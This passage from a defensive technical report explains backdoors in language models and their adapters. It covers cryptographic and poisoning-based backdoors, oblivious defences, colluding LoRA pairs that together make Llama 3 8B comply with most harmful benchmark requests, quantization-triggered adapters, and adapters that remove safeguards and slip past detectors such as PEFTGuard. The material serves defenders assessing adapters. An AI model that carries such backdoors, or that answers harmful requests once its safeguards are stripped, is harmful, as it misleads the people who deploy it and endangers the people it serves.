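Other backdoor constructions can be applied to language models but have different weaknesses. Bogdanov and colleagues describe one by Kalavasis and colleagues that depends on a form of program scrambling far too slow for practical use. It also requires even models without a backdoor to contain scrambled circuits. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into a language model's weights. Nobody can trigger that backdoor without the key, even with full access to the weights, but its presence isn't fully hidden. Static analysis might therefore detect it even though testing could not.

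### Why poisoning can't hide a rule completely

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, turned Goldwasser and colleagues' remark about poisoning into a theorem. Kaneko assumes that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers reaches the model only through the labels on the training examples. If training on those examples can teach the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker also can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

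Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy case, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in training, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and a defender's models with the same amount of data got 85% to 93% right. In the hard case, the rule multiplied the 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. The attacker's models memorised most of the training lists, but on new lists neither the attacker's nor the defender's models did better than chance.

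The theorem offers the IT department limited reassurance because it assumes the defender already has representative examples of triggers, and the department has none for the translation adapter. It also covers only reconstructing a rule, which Kaneko distinguishes from detecting that a backdoor exists. One way to get examples is to search for inputs that set off the behaviour. In Kaneko's tests, this worked when the trigger required up to eight strings to appear together and mostly failed at ten. The search requires running the model, so it isn't static analysis.

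### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a backdoor can sometimes be disarmed using only the model's answers, even if it can't be found. This depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change.

As a simplified example, suppose the correct answer to x is always 3x, and a backdoored model answers correctly except at the trigger, 7, where it answers 0. A user who wants the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 and 5 instead. The model answers 36 and 15, and subtracting gives the correct answer, 21, without the model ever receiving the trigger. Drafting an e-mail has no such formula, so this method doesn't work for the office assistant.

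The 2022 paper suggests other countermeasures. A client can demand proof that the training, including its use of random numbers, ran correctly, and Hong and colleagues recommend a similar proof. This suits a client who only rents computing power, but not one who relies on the company's expertise in choosing how to train. Adding random noise to each input can also disrupt a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to inputs are, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design around it. Further training is also unreliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

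### Adapters that are harmful only in combination

The discussion so far has covered inspecting one adapter at a time. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, built pairs of adapters that are harmless alone and harmful together. (This is Sihao Ding of Mercedes-Benz, not the Ding behind ConfigScan.) In the main pair, one adapter improves the model at writing in the style of Shakespeare and the other improves it at mathematics. When a user adds both to the base model, it largely stops refusing harmful requests, even when the requests contain no trigger. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 8B complied with on two public benchmarks, as judged by the same automatic classifier.

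| Adapters loaded | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 5.6% |
| Shakespeare style only | 0% | 0.9% |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 1.6% |
| Both | 83.9% | 60.5% |

The AdvBench figures overstate the attack's effect, because Ding trained the adapters on other examples from that benchmark, but the HarmBench increase is also large. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed. Combining either adapter with an unrelated coding adapter didn't produce the effect. PEFTGuard classified both adapters as clean, which is unsurprising because its training data contained no similar adapters.

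Ding notes that earlier attacks split between several components, including MergeBackdoor (2025), still generally needed a trigger in the input. In Ding's attack, the combination of adapters is the trigger, and a hub can't check every combination. With 100,000 adapters there are about five billion pairs, before counting groups of three, and attacks using three adapters worked slightly better in Ding's tests. A firm with ten adapters has only 45 pairs and needs to check only the ones it uses. vLLM normally applies one adapter to a request, so the office assistant would combine two only if somebody had merged one into the base model and loaded the other on top. The department could add the two corrections and inspect the sum as one adapter, though Ding doesn't report whether PEFTGuard would flag it.

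An adapter can also be harmful only in combination with a quantized base model, one converted to lower precision. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) presents such an adapter. Its weight statistics are close to those of a harmless adapter, and the attack mostly still works after its smallest weights are removed. The proposed defence runs the adapter with both the full-precision model and the exact quantized copy chosen for deployment, and checks the decisions against known correct answers. If the firm moves the office assistant to the 4-bit copy on its desktop computers, it should test its adapters again with that copy, even if they passed every check with the original.

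### Adapters with no trigger

Some adapters remove a model's safeguards all the time, and their publishers may advertise it. Backdoor detectors are unsuited to finding these adapters because they have no hidden behaviour. For comparison with the colluding pairs, Ding trained a single adapter of this kind, which raised Llama 3 8B's rate of compliance with the harmful requests in HarmBench from 5.6% to 52.5%.

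Behavioural testing finds such an adapter easily. Twenty requests from that benchmark should produce about ten harmful answers with the adapter and one without it. Weights give a weaker signal. Ding used SafeLoRA, which compares an adapter's correction with the difference between a model with safety training and one without. A harmless adapter scored highest and an openly harmful one lowest, but the gap was small and the colluding adapters mostly fell in between.

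A moderate rise in harmful answers isn't proof of bad intent either. Ding's coding adapter, trained only to be useful, raised the HarmBench figure from 5.6% to 16.0%. Intent may not matter much to the firm, which has to decide whether it wants an assistant that answers harmful requests. A team that tests other systems for weaknesses might have good reasons to approve an adapter that lacks safeguards. The allow-list will flag any adapter that nobody at the firm approved, whatever its weights look like.
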